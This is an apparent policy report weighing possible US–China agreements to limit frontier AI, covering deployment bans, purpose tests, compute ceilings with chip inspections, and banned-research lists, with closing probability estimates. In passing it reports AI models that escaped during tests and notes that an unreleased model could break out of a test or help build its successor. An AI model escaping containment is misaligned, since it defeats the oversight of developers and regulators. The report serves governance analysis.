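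In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement from the same meeting, saying that the presidents wanted a human involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both cover only use, so an army could obey them and still develop any military AI it liked.

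The two governments may also have made a future treaty harder to draft. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Campaigners use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but under the new official usage, a ban on super intelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it.

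The European Union's AI Act already contains research exemptions and excludes military systems. EU members disagree about how to regulate frontier models. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. But the Commission is now trying to hold two American companies responsible for models that escaped during tests, so it evidently considers some research within its authority.

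In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up a panel of 40 scientists and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons work by consensus and produced no treaty in their first ten years.

Most countries have no frontier developer, and many seem more worried about missing out on AI than about anyone building too much of it. In 2024 more than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is still courting such countries with open-source AI.

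| Party | Likely position on research (inferred) | What it would probably want in return for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep nearly all of it lawful and defence work closed to inspectors | A way to preserve its lead |
| China | Accept limits on use, resist research limits that freeze it in second place | Easier access to advanced chips |
| European Union | Exempt work before release, perhaps with rules on containment | Compatibility with its own law |
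| States without frontier developers | Few firm views, but hostility to rules that reserve research for two countries | Access to models, chips and training |

### A ban on deployment alone

Talks would most likely start with deployment, because both presidents have already spoken in those terms. One of them might propose that neither country release or deploy a model that can act beyond human control. Each government would give up little by agreeing, and could check much of the other's compliance from public information.

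The main objection would come from people who think that a ban on release makes development respectable. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Its supporters could repeat the point Spain made about tacit acceptance during the cloning talks. They would have a better case than Spain had, because an unreleased model can help build its successor or break out of a test, while a stored embryo does nothing.

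Team Human does not have a vote. The cloning treaty failed because dozens of governments preferred no treaty to a narrow one. No government with a frontier developer has taken that view of AI, so no government in the talks would have a reason to block a text for being narrow. The talks would likely end in a short agreement, probably non-binding, that changes little about the companies' work. The danger is that the research exemption becomes a loophole, rather than that the talks stall. Companies could keep their best models for their own staff and call this research, as Japan did with its whaling.

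Negotiators could reduce that danger by counting internal use as deployment once a company uses more than a set share of its computing power to run an unreleased model. They could also set a date for settling the research question and say what happens if they miss it. France and Germany promised only to "consider" a second cloning treaty, which convinced nobody. An exemption that lapsed after three years unless the parties renewed it would put pressure on them to settle the question, but the United States would probably refuse it for that reason. The parties might still accept a milder default, such as a duty to register large research projects if the talks fail.

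### A purpose test that each state judges for itself

If negotiators tried to ban research as well as deployment, defence ministries would quickly ask for an exemption, and companies would want one for safety research. The easiest way to satisfy both would be to allow work for protective or safety purposes and let each government decide what qualifies. Diplomats could copy the wording from the two AI laws that European governments have negotiated, both of which leave out defence.

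This path would probably produce a signed treaty faster than any other binding one. The treaty would then have the same problems as the Biological Weapons Convention, with accusations that nobody can settle and a long, unsuccessful effort to add inspections. The problem may be worse for AI, because officials can describe almost any advance as defence. A model that finds software flaws can help people attack a power grid or repair one. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported, and by that reasoning all frontier research is defensive.

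A treaty could narrow the test by letting safety researchers study existing models freely but not train stronger ones. It could also have reviewers judge, as the International Court of Justice has, whether a project's scale fits its stated aims. Suppose a company wants 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to study how to monitor AI agents, and its plan lists 200 experiments of about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each. The experiments total 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, one-fiftieth of the request, so a reviewer could refuse the rest without accusing the company of lying.

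Either rule needs a reviewer from outside the project. That is achievable for civilian companies, and the auditors due under the White House accord might eventually take on that role. Military laboratories would have to let a rival power, or an agency that answers to it, read their plans. Governments refused to allow that for germ research and would probably refuse it for AI, which they value more.

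### Numerical limits and monitored facilities

A group of technical experts, or one of the AI companies, might instead propose capping computing power and confining larger research projects to declared data centres, modelled on the single small-scale facility in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A bolder precedent is the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority the sole right to research atomic explosives. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan's inspections and penalties while the United States still had its bombs.

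Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of MIRI's drafters, sets out three ways to check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing:

- The chips themselves could report their work. Scher calls this the gold standard, but today's chips are not secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to tamper with them.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. In a large training run each group has to keep sending the others its updates to the model, so slow connections make training very inefficient. Running a finished model needs little such traffic.
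- The owner could hand over a record of the work, and inspectors could repeat a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match.

A data centre could pass a check for slow connections and still be full of automated researchers. The check separates training from running a model, and assumes that running a model is harmless. That would have been a good solution a few years ago, but a model doing AI research is simply running, and much of reinforcement learning also consists of running a model on practice tasks. Scher allows for the problem in general terms, saying that the line would have to move once someone had trained a dangerous model.

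The American and Chinese governments would both object to the numbers, for opposite reasons. An equal ceiling would give up the American lead, a loss that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* openly accepts. China would ask why it should respect a ceiling while the United States still restricted China's supply of chips. China would also have to reveal how many advanced chips it has, which would be valuable intelligence for an adversary. These are ordinary disputes in arms control, and diplomats can compromise on a number more easily than on the use of embryos in research.

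The bigger problem is the time negotiators would need to agree on a ceiling. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow more capable models the longer the talks went on. If the talks took about two and a half years, as those on the Biological Weapons Convention did, the ceiling would by then allow what takes 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. After five years the figure would be 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than California's threshold for a frontier model. The talks would probably either produce a treaty with inspectors but a ceiling too high to restrict much, or collapse once the experts noticed this problem.

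It would help if the ceiling fell every year unless the parties voted to stop it, with the first cut dated from the opening of the talks. The treaty could also limit each country's total computing for AI research. Otherwise a country could spread its research across many labs that each stay under the ceiling, just as many small chemical laboratories can each stay under 100 grams. Governments could try out inspections before agreeing on the numbers, as the chemical negotiators did. MIRI's draft suits this approach because it includes a plan to build up to the full agreement in stages.

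### A list of banned research

Limiting computing leads to limiting research methods, so someone would eventually propose a list of forbidden research and a technical body to revise it. MIRI's draft already includes both. Scientists would object first, saying the list restricted their freedom, and legislators would ask what they were ratifying. The two governments would then argue about who should sit on the body, since every entry on the list would hurt one country's laboratories more than the other's.

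This approach could fail in either of two ways seen earlier. The parties might never agree on the initial list, just as American officials kept rewriting their definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Or they might agree on one and then fail to update it, as happened with the Novichok nerve agents. With AI, a public list of the most powerful training methods would also help anyone outside the treaty find them. A secret list would avoid that, but researchers wouldn't be allowed to read the rules they had to follow.

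This path would have the best chance if the first list were very short and placed in an annex that legislators could read before they voted. New entries could take effect at once and stay in force unless a majority of the parties removed them. This would reverse MIRI's rule, under which emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them, and would prevent one country from protecting its own discovery with a veto. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that today. This is therefore the least promising of the four paths, even though it comes closest to addressing the concerns of people who want a ban.

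### Reasons to expect AI to go better

Optimists can point out that only a handful of companies can train a frontier model and that two governments could regulate nearly all of them, whereas a biological inspectorate would have had to deal with laboratories everywhere.

Chips are also much easier to count than germs. Scher estimates that about three factories make the key component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory onward. One H100 uses roughly as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a fair-sized town. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly argues that, with enough preparation, checking a limit on AI development need not be harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have already managed.

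Nobody sees a moral line between training a model at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and training one at 10<sup>25</sup> like the one that opponents of embryo research saw in destroying an embryo, so negotiators can bargain over where to set the limit. Some people think that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and they may reject a partial ban as firmly as Costa Rica did, but they don't yet speak for a government.

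AI companies are asking for limits too. OpenAI has proposed some, Anthropic has offered to help measure them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the White House accord only "a start", according to Basu. The chemical industry took longer to accept inspections.

Scher adds that superintelligence would destroy its owner as well as its owner's enemies. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. If both governments believed it, most of the difficulties above would shrink.

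### Military value, cheaper training and AI researchers

That last condition is hard to meet. The Soviet Union built an enormous arsenal of germ weapons even though they can also infect the side that uses them. Governments have found it easiest to ban weapons that their generals could do without, and the United States had given up germ weapons before the treaty negotiations got going. But American officials talk about AI as something to win, and nobody has told the generals to do without it.

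The historical precedents are also weaker than they look. Scher cites the biological and chemical weapons conventions to show that banning research is "only a little crazy", but those treaties ban developing and making weapons, not research as such. His other precedent, the American secrecy law for nuclear information, is a national law that he calls controversial. Baker's comparison with the nuclear agreements between the superpowers has a similar gap. Those agreements mostly relied on counting missiles and launchers and did not restrict weapons research, so they are good evidence that inspectors could count chips but little evidence that they could enforce limits on research. Scher calls the research ban one of the weak points of the plan.

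He also compares the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This overstates the difference, since the first figure is annual sales and the second is the value of a whole company. But the underlying point holds, because governments would be limiting one of the most valuable industries in the world, while CFC makers had substitutes to sell.

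Corporate support is narrower than it looks. OpenAI's proposed limit applies to pretraining and would leave research on algorithms lawful. Chemical companies accepted strict rules on Schedule 1 chemicals because they sold hardly any of them, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict what AI companies most want to sell. AI companies probably do want a limit that applies to all of them, but they may not want inspectors reading their research.

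Cheaper training weakens the argument based on the small number of developers and the ability to count chips, because each year more people can train a model of a given ability with fewer chips. Open-source models weaken it further, because anyone can download one and do research with it, and governments can't recall those copies by treaty.

AI that does research could make inspection harder in one way and easier in another. Interviews and whistleblowers help inspectors keep track of a few thousand scientists, but a company that relies on automated agents needs fewer scientists who might talk. But agents run on chips in a known building and can leave a complete record of what they did, which human scientists can't. An inspector with full access to those records could see more of an AI laboratory than anyone has ever seen of a biological one. Companies and their governments would have to grant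 that access, and the records are currently among their most valuable secrets.

On balance, AI resembles chemical weapons in its materials and biological weapons in its research. A limit on chips and training is therefore feasible if the politics change, but a limit on research is unlikely even then.

### Rough likelihoods

The percentages below are this report's judgement and do not come from a model or survey. Each is the probability that a given outcome will be the most far-reaching agreement on AI that the United States and China have both accepted by the end of 2030.

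| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond talks, a safety channel and statements on military decisions | 30% |
| A non-binding text on wider risks, with research left out or mentioned vaguely | 50% |
| A binding limit on release or use, with research lawful | 10% |
| A binding limit on training with some inspection, but most research on algorithms lawful | 7% |
| A binding limit that also bans particular research | 3% |

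There is a four in five chance of no binding limit, and a dispute over research would usually not be the main cause. American opposition to binding rules and distrust between the two governments would often stop the talks before anyone discussed a research exemption. If formal negotiations on a binding text opened and then failed, there would be perhaps a one in four chance that research was the main reason. That chance would be higher for talks on training limits, where inspectors would need to see inside the laboratories, and close to zero for a ban on deployment alone.

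The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. A binding limit would become somewhat more likely if a written text from that meeting mentioned the development of AI, and not only its use. If they sign nothing, these figures would change little, because their talks earlier in the year also ended without a signature, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

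A disaster would matter far more. If an unreleased model killed people, the combined chance of the three binding outcomes might double to about 40 per cent, and negotiators would find it much harder to leave research and internal use out of the text. A disaster caused by a released model would make a limit on release more likely but might leave the research exemption intact.

Successful trials of chip inspections that satisfied both Chinese and American engineers would raise the 7 per cent to perhaps 12. Evidence that small groups could match frontier models on a few dozen chips would lower it, because inspectors would have too much to watch. The next American president takes office in January 2029. New presidents have changed their country's position on almost every restriction in this field's history, in both directions, and two years would be enough time to sign a short agreement but probably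 not to negotiate inspections.
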